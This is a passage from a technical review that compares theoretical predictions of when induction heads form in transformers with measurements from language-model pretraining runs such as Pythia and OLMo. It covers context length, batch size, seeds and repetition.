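$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt} \approx \frac{1-\gamma}{N}, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{\gamma\, e^{\alpha}}{2N^2}, \qquad \frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx \beta\,\frac{d\beta}{dt}$$

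Untrained attention averages over the $2N$ tokens of the context, one of which is the correct label, so the label makes up $1/(2N)$ of the average. The **output weight, $\gamma$,** passes this average to the output, which is slightly better than predicting nothing, and the gradient on $\gamma$ is proportional to $1/N$.

The gradient with respect to the second-layer match, $\beta$, contains the factor $1/(2N)$ twice. The untrained first layer copies only about $1/(2N)$ of the right item to the label's position, so a larger $\beta$ hardly raises the attention score. The second layer also gives the label only about $1/(2N)$ of its attention, so a small increase in the score has little effect on the output. The gradient is also proportional to $\gamma$, because improving the match doesn't help until the output layer uses the result.

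Strengthening the previous-token link, $\alpha$, improves copying in the first layer, which helps only as far as the second layer uses the copies. The gradient for $\alpha$ is therefore about $\beta$ times the gradient for $\beta$. It starts at zero and catches up with the gradient for $\beta$ once $\beta$ passes 1.

These formulas also give approximate constants, which the theorem doesn't. Once $\gamma$ is close to 1, $\beta$ and $\alpha$ follow the same two equations as the weights and the attention gap in the toy model of Zucchet and colleagues, with $1/(2N^2)$ in place of $1/(\sqrt d\,T)$. So $\alpha \approx \beta^2/2$, and the loss drops after about $\sqrt{2\pi}\,N^2 \approx 2.5N^2$ time units. For $N = 100$, $\gamma$ reaches 1/2 after about 70 time units, $\beta$ after about 9,700 and $\alpha$ after about 17,000, and the loss drops after about 25,000. For $N = 200$, it drops after about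 100,000.

Muşat and colleagues simulated the three-parameter model for several values of $N$ and found the predicted order and the approach to quadratic growth. The simulation shares the theorem's assumptions, so it confirms the algebra more than its relevance to other models. The most restrictive assumption may be that the query asks about the last pair, which means only one label comes after the queried item and can receive a copy of it. If the query asks about an earlier pair, every later label also receives a weak copy, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

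### Order in the weights and order in the attention

The order $\gamma, \beta, \alpha$ describes weights, whereas researchers usually measure attention. The two can differ. In the three-parameter model, the first layer's attention to the previous token is $p = e^\alpha/(e^\alpha + 2N - 2)$, and the second layer's attention to the correct label depends on the product $\beta p$. Dividing the exact equation for $\alpha$ by the one for $\beta$ and integrating gives

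$$\alpha + \frac{e^\alpha - 1}{2N-2} = \frac{\beta^2}{2}$$

at every moment of training. With $N = 100$, this means that when the previous-token head puts 50% of its attention in the right place, the induction head is still at about 3%. By the time the induction head reaches 50%, the previous-token head is at about 90%. So $\beta$ reaches 1/2 before $\alpha$ does, but the previous-token head is the first to have a sharp attention pattern.

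The gap between the formation of the two heads is short. With about 1% of the plateau left, even the previous-token head has only 10% of its attention on the right token. Unless checkpoints are very close together, the two heads will seem to form at once. Zucchet and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a similar task and saw a single drop in the loss, with both attention patterns developing simultaneously. This is compatible with the theorem but doesn't confirm which head forms first.

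### One match or two

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, studied a version of the task that needs no previous-token head. Each item shares a token with its label, so the model only has to match the query with the right token and read off the label. Their theory reduces attention to two numbers, the strength of the match and the weight on the retrieved label. If the model can't memorise the items, in-context learning appears after

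$$t_{\text{ICL}} \approx \sqrt{2\pi}\,N\,e^{-m_0}$$

where $m_0$ is the initial strength of the match. The constant is the same as in the estimate for the full induction head, but $N$ replaces $N^2$. For $N = 100$ and $m_0 = 0$, that is about 250 time units instead of 25,000.

Nguyen and Reddy trained about 100 one-layer transformers for each of several context lengths, and the median time did grow linearly with context length. It also grew linearly in a two-layer transformer, so the scaling depends on the number of attention patterns the task requires rather than the number of layers available. A language model usually has to find the previous token as well as the matching one, so the quadratic law is more relevant than the linear one, unless training on something other than in-context learning has already produced a previous-token head.

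The formula also predicts how much the timing varies between random seeds. Because $m_0$ appears in an exponent, a run whose $m_0$ is 0.5 lower takes about 1.6 times as long. Bell-shaped variation in the initial weights therefore gives a lopsided distribution of times with a tail of very late runs, which the trained transformers also had.

### The associative-recall fit

Zucchet and colleagues provide a test with fewer idealisations. They used standard two-layer transformers with MLPs and layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors between layers, and trained them with the Adam optimizer. The task was associative recall, which is again a list of pairs and a query. They defined the end of the plateau as the time when accuracy reached 5%, and fitted

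$$T_{\text{plateau}} = 0.55\; N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\; N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25}$$

where $N_{\text{tokens}}$ is the vocabulary size and $N_{\text{pairs}}$ the number of pairs in the context. Doubling the vocabulary makes the plateau about 1.7 times longer, and doubling the number of pairs makes it about 4.8 times longer.

Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the exponent for pairs is high because the model has to learn two sparse attention patterns together, each contributing a power of the context length. The gradient of $\beta$ in the work of Muşat and colleagues contains two such factors. But the closeness of 2.25 to 2 may be partly luck. On the single-token regression task, using Adam and a full transformer lowered the exponent for sequence length from 0.99 to 0.80, and two patterns at 0.80 each would give 1.6. The fit supports the idea that needing two attention patterns makes the timing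 much more sensitive to context length, but not that the timing scales with the exact square of context length.

The theory explains less about the effect of vocabulary size. In the three-parameter model, the inputs are orthogonal vectors and their dimension drops out of the equations, so vocabulary size has no effect on timing. Zucchet and colleagues link the exponent of 0.79 to the output mapping, which takes longer to learn when there are more tokens. They suggest that the exponent is fairly low because the residual stream already provides much of this mapping.

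Repetition shortened the plateau in the same experiments. When the query's pair appeared several times in the context, the transformers learned up to about four times faster. When two tokens were the query more often than the rest across the whole training set, the transformers learned about twice as fast. Both speed-ups were measured on test sequences without repetition. With too much repetition, the models learned shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent value in the context, which lowered the training loss but failed on the test sequences.

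### Competition from memorised associations

In-weights learning can slow the formation of an induction head. If the model already predicts "Obama" after "Barack", an induction head that predicts the same word barely lowers the loss, so it receives hardly any gradient.

Nguyen and Reddy first measured this effect using a fixed set of $K$ items with fixed labels. In their equations, the gradient for in-context learning is proportional to the average probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label, which starts at 1/2 and falls as the MLP memorises the set. If memorisation finishes first, in-context learning never appears. The time to memorise grew as about $K^{0.7}$. Since the time to learn in context is proportional to $N$, the number of items at which in-context learning starts to develop before memorisation finishes should grow as $N^{1/0.7}$, or about $N^{1.43}$, and the measured exponent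 was 1.41. Near that threshold, most runs either learned in context fairly early or not at all.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) derived the effect for a two-layer induction head in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*. With fixed associations between tokens, training stays in 28 dimensions instead of 19, and four of them matter most. Three are $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and the fourth, $\delta$, is the strength of a direct route from the current token to its usual partner. This route needs no attention pattern, and in their experiments $\delta$ was almost fully learned before the other three had changed much.

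Their theorem uses two properties of the data:

- $f_r$ is the fraction of tokens that are rare, meaning that the model never sees them often enough to memorise anything about them.
- $f_v$ is the fraction of cases in which a common token's next token is not its usual partner.

Memory answers a query correctly if the token is common and its usual partner comes next, which happens with probability $(1-f_r)(1-f_v)$. Only the remaining queries train the induction head, so its gradient shrinks by the factor

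$$1-(1-f_r)(1-f_v) = f_r + (1-f_r)f_v$$

This holds in the limit of a large vocabulary and complete memorisation. For example, if 10% of tokens are rare and common tokens have an unusual successor 20% of the time, the factor is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$. This factor applies equally to $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, so gradient flow takes the same path at 28% of the speed. The plateau is therefore about 3.6 times as long as without the memorised associations.

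A second theorem covers burstiness, the tendency of a word to appear several times in one document and not at all in most others. If each pair appears $b$ times in its context on average, and the context contains many more than $b$ pairs, the gradient for the induction head is $b$ times as large. Assuming that both theorems apply together, setting $b = 3$ in the example above gives an overall factor of 0.84, so burstiness almost cancels the effect of memorisation.

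Because the dependence on $b$ is linear, burstiness can't work by shortening the effective context, as the 2025 paper suggested it does. Under the theorem, three repetitions shorten the plateau by only a factor of three, whereas they would shorten it ninefold if $N/b$ replaced $N$ in the quadratic law. Repetition gives the second layer more correct targets, but each label still has only one token just before it, and the first layer has to find that token among the same number of others.

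These results also show that repetition can speed up or slow down learning, depending on what is repeated. In the recall experiments of Zucchet and colleagues, learning sped up when some tokens were queries more often, though the model still had to read their partners from the context. When a fixed pair is repeated throughout the training data, the model can memorise it, and the induction head forms more slowly.

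### Predictions that language models can test

The times below are ratios, with everything else held fixed.

| Property or change | Prediction | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the weights | Output weights, then the second-layer match, then the previous-token link | Theorem, Muşat and colleagues (2025) |
| Order of the attention patterns | Previous-token head sharpens slightly before the induction head | Follows from the same equations |
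| Order of the predictions | Uniform, then single-token counts, then pair counts | Experiments on Markov chains, Edelman and colleagues |
| Twice as many pairs in the context | Plateau 4 times as long | Theorem, Muşat and colleagues (2025) |
| | 4.8 times as long | Fit, Zucchet and colleagues |
| | Twice as long if one attention match is enough | Theory and experiments, Nguyen and Reddy |
| Twice the vocabulary | Plateau 1.7 times as long | Fit, Zucchet and colleagues |
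| Relevant pair appears $b$ times in the context | Plateau $b$ times shorter | Theorem, Musat and colleagues (2026) |
| Some tokens are queries more often, with changing partners | Plateau up to about 2 times shorter | Experiments, Zucchet and colleagues |
| Model has memorised the common associations | Plateau longer by $1/(f_r + (1-f_r)f_v)$ | Theorem, Musat and colleagues (2026) |

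## When do induction heads form in real pretraining runs, and how much does this vary with model size and seed?

In the language models studied so far, induction heads form early, within the first few billion tokens of training and sometimes within the first hundred million. The timing depends mainly on batch size and context size. Model size has no measurable effect between 50 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and in small models a different random seed typically shifts the timing by less than 20%. It is much harder to predict which attention heads will become induction heads. In toy models this depends on the initial weights, and in large models the set of induction heads keeps changing long after they first form.

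### The first measurements

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, each trained once. Most were small, with one to six layers, and some of these had no MLP blocks. Six were full-scale models with 13 million to 13 billion non-embedding parameters. In the models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared and in-context learning improved within the same short window of training. Before this window, the loss at token 500 was less than 0.15 nats below the loss at token 50. Afterwards the difference was about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. The final difference was almost the same in a tiny two-layer model as in the 13-billion-parameter model.

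"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" puts the window in which induction heads form at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and at 1 to 3 billion for the small models. It isn't clear that the larger models formed them later, because their checkpoints are much further apart. The small models have a checkpoint every 50 updates, or about 52 million tokens. The full-scale models have one only each time the number of updates doubles, so most of them have checkpoints at about 2.1 and 4.3 billion tokens and none in between.

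One-layer models, unlike the others, never formed induction heads. Their in-context learning stayed weak, and their loss curves had no bump. To test whether the missing second layer was the reason, Olsson and colleagues trained models with the smeared-key design, which makes a previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models with smeared keys did go through the phase change, and two-layer models with smeared keys went through it earlier than ordinary two-layer models. This is the best early evidence that the delay before induction heads form is related to assembling the two halves of the mechanism, because changing one half changed when the phase change occurred.

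The agreement between sizes is weaker evidence than the same number of independent runs would provide, because all the models trained on a given dataset read the same text in the same order. Something in the text could have set the common timing. A second set of small models, trained only on books, went through the phase change in the same way, which makes that explanation less likely.

### A law based on batch size and context size

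The small models of Olsson and colleagues all had a context of 8,192 tokens and processed about a million tokens per update, so comparing them can't reveal how either setting affects when induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues varied both. Their main model was a two-layer, GPT-2-style transformer with 50 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens of English web text. In one series of runs, they varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences, with the context fixed at 1,024 tokens. In the other, they varied the context from 4 to 2,048 tokens, with the batch size fixed at 16 sequences.

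No induction head formed at context lengths of 4, 8 or 16 tokens, and they excluded those runs, leaving 15 runs of the small model. They added seven configurations each of a 12-layer model with 125 million parameters and a 24-layer model with 350 million. They also measured six models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a suite that the research group EleutherAI released with its checkpoints. The total was 35 models.

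Taking the first bend in the best head's prefix-matching curve as the emergence point, they fitted the logarithm of the number of updates, $U$, as a linear function of the logarithms of the batch size $B$ and the context size $C$. The result is

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Multiplying by $BC$, the number of tokens per update, gives the number of tokens at the emergence point:

$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

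The exponents mean that with larger batches or longer contexts, induction heads form after fewer updates but more tokens. Doubling the batch size cuts the updates by 23% and raises the tokens by 55%. Doubling the context length cuts the updates by 35% and raises the tokens by 30%.

So the number of tokens at which induction heads form depends on the training settings, and the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is specific to one laboratory's settings. For the same architecture and data, with a context of 1,024, the law predicts that they emerge at about 19 million tokens with a batch size of 4 and at about 400 million with a batch size of 512.

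The law is a regression, and no part of it is derived from a solvable model. It has no learning-rate term because all the GPT-2-style runs used the same peak learning rate.

### How accurate is the law?

Take a batch size of 16 and a context of 1,024. The law gives

$$\ln U = 13.26 - 0.37\ln 16 - 0.62\ln 1024 \approx 7.94$$

or about 2,800 updates, which is 46 million tokens. Aoyama and colleagues trained this configuration with three random seeds and observed about 3,200 updates on average. The difference is smaller than the distance between neighbouring checkpoints, which at this stage are 10 million tokens, or about 610 updates, apart.

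They repeated five other configurations in the same way. The predictions below come from the rounded formula. The observed values are averages over three seeds, and the last column gives the standard deviation between seeds as a percentage.

| Batch size | Context size | Updates predicted | Updates observed | Spread between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 15% |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 16% |
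| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 7% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 2% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 5% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 8% |

The law is right to within a factor of about 1.6, over a range in which the number of updates varies by a factor of 25. The errors don't look like noise, though, because the worst prediction is for the configuration in which the seeds agree best. When the context grows from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, the law predicts a 35% drop in the number of updates, but the observed drop is 11%. When the batch grows from 128 to 512 sequences, the predicted drop is 40% and the observed drop is 16%. The benefit of more tokens per update seems to level off towards the large settings that serious pretraining runs use. The batch comparison calls for some caution because, at a batch size of 128, the emergence point falls between checkpoints at 100 and 200 million tokens, which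 are about 760 updates apart.

Aoyama and colleagues also noticed the levelling off. In another series, with a batch size of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, the emergence point may even have moved later again for the longest contexts. They say it is unclear whether this reversal is systematic, and that the law may apply only to contexts shorter than those where it occurs.

The main measure of fit is a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens. This somewhat overstates how well the law fits, because both numbers depend on $BC$, which ranges from about 500 to 2 million. Even if a rule predicted the same number of updates for every run, its token counts would correlate strongly with the observed ones.

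The cross-validation is more informative because it uses updates. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the law to 28 of the models, predicted the other seven, and repeated this until every model had been held out once. The held-out $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a rule that always guesses the average, was between 0.77 and 0.93, and mostly between 0.8 and 0.9. That is a good result for a formula with three constants. But the held-out models often had the same settings as models in the fit, so the result shows that the law interpolates well but is weaker evidence about extrapolation.

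The constants also depend on which runs go into the fit. When Aoyama and colleagues used only the six configurations in the table, the batch exponent averaged 0.47 across the three seeds, outside the 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.45 from the full set. This has a limited effect on the predictions because the other constants shift to compensate. For Pythia's settings, the full law gives about 390 updates, and the averaged constants from the six small configurations give about 330. Runs of two-layer models with 50 million parameters are therefore enough to approximate the full law's prediction for models a hundred times larger.

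The law fits the models of Olsson and colleagues less well. They were trained with a context of 8,192 tokens and about 1.05 million tokens per update, or 128 sequences per batch. For these settings the law predicts a change at about 360 updates, or 0.4 billion tokens, but the small models went through the phase change at 1 to 3 billion. Part of the gap arises because the law dates the first bend in the curve, not the whole change. The context length, four times longer than any in the fit, and the learning rate warmup, which lasted until 1.5 billion tokens, may also contribute. For long-context runs, the law's prediction will probably be too early, possibly by several times.

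### Does model size matter?

Aoyama and colleagues dropped model size from their regression because its coefficient was −0.003, with a p-value of 0.97. A small or noisy sample can also produce a high p-value, so the confidence interval is a better guide to whether size matters. It runs from −0.130 to 0.125, so the data are compatible with anything from a 45% decrease to a 78% increase in the number of updates when a model becomes a hundred times larger. Either change would be small compared with the effects of batch and context size. The interval rules out a strong dependence on model size, such as an emergence point proportional to the number of parameters.

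The models range from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, a factor of about 140. That is closer to two orders of magnitude than to the three Aoyama and colleagues describe. The models also differ in depth, with two layers in the smallest and 24 in the 350-million-parameter one.

Up to 350 million parameters, the evidence comes from models trained with several different batch and context sizes. Above that, it comes only from Pythia, and all six Pythia models share a single configuration, with a batch size of 1,024 and a context of 2,048. For this configuration the law gives

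$$\ln U = 13.26 - 0.37\ln 1024 - 0.62\ln 2048 \approx 5.97$$

or about 390 updates. At 2.1 million tokens per update, that is 0.8 billion tokens. So the claim that size makes no difference in billion-parameter models rests on one training setting. If larger models responded differently to batch size, for example, these data couldn't reveal it.

Pythia's checkpoints also limit how precisely emergence can be timed. The early ones include updates 256, 512 and 1,000, and the predicted emergence point lies between the first two. If emergence times differ by less than a factor of two between model sizes, the difference is therefore hard to see.

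Model size also made little difference in other measurements on Pythia. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked the attention heads that models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters use for simple tasks, such as completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest set of connections that preserves at least 80% of the model's performance, then scored the heads in that set for induction behaviour. In most of the models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion training tokens.

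Larger models weren't consistently faster at learning the tasks either. On the John and Mary task, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned about as fast as the one with 160 million. Tigges and colleagues suggest that there is a maximum rate at which the heads needed for a task can form, and that this limits how fast large models learn.

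The 2 billion tokens of Tigges and colleagues and the 0.8 billion of the law refer to different points on the same curve. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) gives more detailed figures for the Pythia model with a billion parameters. Xu measured how much attention each head gives to the correct token in random sequences, relative to a uniform baseline. At update 512, or 1.1 billion tokens, the head that later became the strongest induction head was at 3.9 times the baseline. At update 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, the best head in the model was at 125 times, so most of the rise happened between these two checkpoints. A first bend at update 390 (0.8 billion tokens) would fit these figures, but so would a somewhat later one, which the levelling off at large batches would suggest.

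### Why OLMo seems so late

Xu also dates the formation of the induction circuit in OLMo 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to about 23 billion tokens, which appears to contradict the law. The model's checkpoints imply about 2.1 million tokens per update, the same as for Pythia. At that rate, the law gives 0.8 billion tokens for a context of 2,048 tokens and 0.7 billion for a context of 4,096. The reported figure is about 30 times the law's values.

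Most of the gap comes from the definition. Xu counts the circuit as formed when at least three heads give the correct token 50 times the baseline attention. In OLMo, that first happened at the 23-billion-token checkpoint. But two of the three heads that make up the final circuit had passed the threshold at 10 billion tokens, and one had passed it at 2 billion. Waiting for three heads instead of one accounts for a factor of about 11.

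The remaining factor of two and a half to three falls before the earliest available checkpoint, at 2 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues left the OLMo family out of their study because of this gap. The first induction head in OLMo 1B could have appeared at 0.8 billion tokens, as the law predicts, or at 1.9 billion, so OLMo is compatible with the law but is a weak test of it.

The same problem affects the third model that Xu examined, OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only a few of the many MLP blocks. Its first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, and by then it already had at least five induction heads. A late date in this kind of comparison often reflects only which checkpoints were examined. Even for Pythia 1B, Xu's main comparison gives a date of about 6 billion tokens because it includes no checkpoint between 1.1 and 6.3 billion.

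There may still be a real difference in how many heads form after the first. Pythia 1B had at least five heads above the threshold by 6.3 billion tokens, whereas OLMo 1B had fewer than five at every checkpoint Xu examined. The two models differ in training data and architectural details, and there is only one run of each, so the cause is unknown. The law of Aoyama and colleagues covers only the onset, not how many heads follow.

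### Variation between seeds

The random seed determines the initial weights and usually the order of the training data. In the six configurations that Aoyama and colleagues repeated, the standard deviation of the emergence point over three seeds was between 0.008 and 0.064 in $\log_{10} U$, or about 2 to 16%. The seed therefore affects the emergence point much less than batch or context size does, and the variation between seeds is smaller than some of the law's errors.

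However, three seeds would usually miss rare events, such as the very late runs in Nguyen and Reddy's toy experiments. The runs of each configuration also share the same checkpoints, so if the checkpoints are far apart, the fitted bends may agree more closely than the true emergence points do.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger set of seeds for Pythia. It adds nine training runs to the original at each of five sizes between 14 and 410 million parameters, making ten seeds per size and fifty runs in total. The new runs differ in both their initial weights and the composition of their batches, so a shared stream of text cannot explain any common timing. At all five sizes, accuracy on multiple-choice tests began to rise at around update 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, and the seeds generally behaved alike. Only two runs ended with unusual accuracy for their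 size, both of them 410-million-parameter models whose training loss had spiked.

This supports stable timing only indirectly, because van der Wal and colleagues didn't measure induction heads in these tests. They connect update 1,000 with induction heads by citing Olsson and colleagues and Tigges and colleagues. They also tested accuracy at only some of the checkpoints, which in the relevant period were updates 512, 1,000 and 3,000. If the heads formed at update 600 with one seed and at 900 with another, the accuracy curves could look the same. The fifty runs do make it unlikely that the heads form several times later with some seeds than with others. Finding out whether the spread in Pythia is as small as 2 to 16% would require prefix-matching scores for every seed and more saved checkpoints between updates 256 and 1,000.

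Models trained with different seeds began to give meaningful answers at the same time, but their individual answers differed. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), peaked at about 0.7 around update 1,000 and then fell to about 0.5 by update 10,000.

### The heads change while the function stays

The same separation between timing and content appears inside the models. Xu compared the first heads to pass the induction threshold in each model with those above it at the end of training. The overlap (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.33 for Pythia 1B, 0.33 for OLMo 1B and 0.29 for OLMoE. With thresholds between 30 and 100 times the baseline instead of 50, the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5.

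Models can arrive at similar numbers in different ways. OLMo started with one head, gained two and lost none. Pythia and OLMoE also lost strong heads. The two best induction heads in OLMoE's first checkpoint gave the correct token 165 and 156 times the baseline attention, but by the end of training these figures had fallen to 3 and 1. In Pythia, one head that was absent from the early circuit finished at 113 times the baseline.

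Losing the attention pattern doesn't always mean losing the job. Xu tested this by switching off heads and measuring accuracy on sequences that require induction:

- In Pythia, three heads that later lost the pattern were important at first. Removing them soon after formation cost 10.2 percentage points of accuracy. By the end of training, removing them made no difference. They had become attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their attention on the first token whatever it is.
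- In OLMoE, the head that fell from 156 times the baseline to 1 still mattered at the end. Removing it cost 3.1 points, at a stage when the whole model scored only 4 to 5% on this test. The head had switched to attending to the previous copy of the current token.

Finding the previous copy is the first step of an alternative induction route that Olsson and colleagues saw signs of in GPT-2, so the OLMoE head had probably taken on a different role in induction. A prefix-matching score misses this change because it counts only attention to the token after the previous copy. The overlap of one third therefore somewhat overstates how much of the working circuit OLMoE replaced. The overlap is a fairer measure for Pythia, where the heads that dropped out had become useless for induction.

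Tigges and colleagues found the same kind of stability in function. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the heads that carry out the John and Mary task changed during training, but the algorithm they implement stayed the same. Individual heads took up a role and later performed it more weakly or stopped performing it, but accuracy on the task didn't fall.

Xu's results come from one run per model, so they show that the heads change over time but don't show how much they differ between seeds. Xu expects the heads that join or leave to vary from run to run.

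### Competition at initialisation

It is easier to study why one pair of heads forms the induction circuit instead of another in a toy model. Musat and colleagues (2026) trained an attention-only transformer with three layers and one head per layer to find an earlier pair and complete it. Any two of the three heads can form an induction circuit, so there are three possible solutions: layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3.

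They varied two of the initial weights and recorded which circuit the model ended up with. One weight, $\beta$, sets how strongly layer 2 matches what layer 1 has copied. The other, $\beta''$, sets how strongly layer 3 matches what layer 2 has copied. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tends to win when $\beta''$, the weight it uses, starts out large. The circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefits from a large $\beta$, although it doesn't use that weight. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seems to need both weights to be large, although of the two, it uses only $\beta$.

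Musat and colleagues attribute this to which circuits can share parts. The two circuits that start in layer 1 both use that layer to copy the previous token, so they reinforce each other, and the boundary between them is gradual. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 needs layer 2 for copying, which conflicts with using that layer for matching. Its boundaries with the other two are sharp, so a slight change in the initial weights can change the outcome. A large $\beta''$ may help the circuit in layers 1 and 2 by strengthening the one in layers 2 and 3, which holds back the one in layers 1 and 3. The training curves for 12 seeds seem to support this account, though it remains an interpretation of a very small model.

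A real transformer has far more pairs of heads that could form an induction circuit than the toy model does. Pythia 1B has 16 layers with 8 heads each, which gives 7,680 pairs of heads in different layers. With so many spare heads, conflicts like the one in the toy model should matter less, but predicting from the initial weights which pair will form the circuit looks infeasible for now.

The large number of candidates may also help explain why the timing is so regular. The emergence point depends on whichever pair of heads forms the circuit first, and the earliest of many random times varies less than any single one. The toy models with a long tail of late runs had only one or a few candidate heads. By this reasoning, larger models would form induction heads slightly earlier because they have more heads, but the gain would grow slowly with the number of candidates and could easily fit inside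 the confidence interval for model size. This is a conjecture, which could be tested by training models that differ only in the number of heads per layer, with many seeds each, to see whether the spread shrinks as heads are added.

Because of this turnover, researchers comparing a theory with checkpoints should follow the score of the best head at each checkpoint, as Aoyama and colleagues do. If they instead picked an induction head from the finished model and traced it backwards, they could choose one that formed late in Pythia's training and date the phase change billions of tokens too late.

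## Do the predicted timings match the observed ones?

The predicted timings mostly do not match the observed ones. The solvable models' best-defined prediction is that longer contexts delay induction heads, but in language models, longer contexts have mostly made induction heads form earlier. Extra repetition in the text seems to shift the start of in-context learning less than the theory implies. The predicted order of events is partly right, and model size matters as little as the theory suggests. Some predictions have not yet been tested in a language model.

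| Prediction | Result in language models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling the context multiplies the updates by 4 to 4.8 | Multiplies them by about 0.65 | Fails at small batch sizes, open at large ones |
| Repeating the relevant pair $b$ times makes the plateau $b$ times shorter | A steeper rise, with no clear shift in its start | Probably too strong |
| Memorised pairs come before the induction head | They do | Holds |
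| The previous-token head sharpens just before the induction head | It reportedly forms first, in a separate stage | Order holds, gap doesn't |
| Output weights grow first and the previous-token link last | No measurement of these weights | Not tested |
| Model size doesn't affect the timing | No measurable effect up to 6.9 billion parameters | Holds |
| Doubling the vocabulary multiplies the updates by 1.7 | No controlled comparison | Not tested |
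| Memorisation slows the induction head by a known factor | No controlled comparison | Not tested |

### Context length

In the recall task, a context of $N$ pairs has $2N$ tokens, so doubling the context doubles $N$. This multiplies the number of updates by 4 under the theorem of Muşat and colleagues, by 4.8 under the fit of Zucchet and colleagues, and by 0.65 under the empirical law of Aoyama and colleagues. The theorem and the law also disagree when training is measured in tokens. Each update uses twice as many tokens after a doubling, so the factor becomes 8 under the theorem and 1.3 under the law. Over the five doublings from 64 to 2,048 tokens, the theorem predicts about a thousand times as many updates, whereas the measured number fell from 20,300 to 2,900.

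Aoyama and colleagues suggest that the two results reflect different effects of a longer context:

- **More tokens per update.** Each extra position is another prediction, so the gradient is less noisy.
- **More repeated pairs.** A longer stretch of text gives an induction head more chances to be right.
- **Harder retrieval.** The relevant token is further away, among more irrelevant ones.

The theorem covers only harder retrieval. It uses the population loss, so extra tokens have no noise to remove. Each sequence has exactly one query, and the answer is always in the context.

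In real text, the number of repeated token pairs grows quickly with context length. In 64-token chunks of the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, about 17% of tokens have already occurred in the chunk, and about 7% of those are followed by the same token as before. In 2,048-token chunks, the figures are 53% and 17%. Multiplying the two percentages for each chunk length gives the approximate share of tokens at which an induction head would be right, which rises from 1.2% to 8.9%.

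The law allows a rough separation of the three effects. Doubling the batch size doubles the tokens per update without changing the sequences, and it multiplies the number of updates by 0.77. If the extra tokens from a longer context have the same effect, a factor of 0.84 remains for more repeated pairs and harder retrieval together. So more tokens per update can't be the whole explanation, and within the range of the law the extra repetition outweighs the harder retrieval. The 95% intervals for the two exponents, 0.29 to 0.45 for batch size and 0.47 to 0.76 for context size, don't overlap, which supports this. In the six configurations with three seeds each, the exponents are closer, at 0.47 and 0.59, so the remaining factor may be nearer to 0.92.

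The recall task also differs from text in where the loss applies. It counts one prediction per sequence, at the end. A language model predicts every token, and the early positions of a long context are still short-context problems. Let $g(i)$ be the chance that an induction head would be right at position $i$. While both attention patterns are untrained, the gradient from that position is roughly proportional to $g(i)/i^2$. With very large batches, the number of updates should then grow as

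$$U(C) \propto \frac{C}{\sum_{i \le C} g(i)/i^2}$$

With the repetition rates of web text, doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens gives a factor of about 1.9 instead of 4. This is only a rough adaptation of the theory and ignores the penalty for wrong guesses, but it suggests that much of the factor of 4 comes from the design of the task.

### Do longer contexts delay emergence when batches are large?

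Large-batch runs are the fairest test of the theory because they come closest to the population loss it assumes. More tokens per update should also stop helping in these runs. Aoyama and colleagues connect the levelling off beyond 128 sequences per batch with the critical batch size, beyond which a larger batch hardly improves the gradient estimate.

At a batch size of 128, the trend may reverse, with induction heads forming later again at the longest contexts. The paper's tentative explanation is that the benefits of more tokens per update and more repeated pairs both saturate, leaving harder retrieval as the dominant effect.

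The short training runs are another reason to doubt the reversal, besides the wide gaps between checkpoints. The runs end after a billion tokens, which is only about 1,900 updates with a context of 4,096, and the learning rate falls for most of them. A head that forms after several hundred updates therefore forms at a lower learning rate than it would in a longer run, which alone could delay it.

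The runs with a batch size of 16 provide better evidence of a trend. Each doubling of the context cut the number of updates by 42% on average between 64 and 256 tokens, by 31% between 256 and 1,024, and by 11% between 1,024 and 2,048. The benefit shrinks as the context grows, but it does not reverse within the range tested. Harder retrieval might also help explain why the long-context models of Olsson and colleagues formed induction heads later than the law predicts.

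A better test would use the same learning-rate schedule in every run, checkpoints every few dozen updates, and batches so large that adding sequences no longer helps. Under these conditions, longer contexts should delay the onset of in-context learning if the theory applies, but continue to bring it forward if the law still holds.

### Repetition

Aoyama and colleagues ran the closest test of the burstiness theorem on natural text. They varied the share of training chunks that contain at least one repeated pair from 30% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points, and kept the batch and context sizes constant. They selected whole chunks instead of editing the text. They used chunks of only 64 tokens because almost every 1,024-token stretch repeats some pair.

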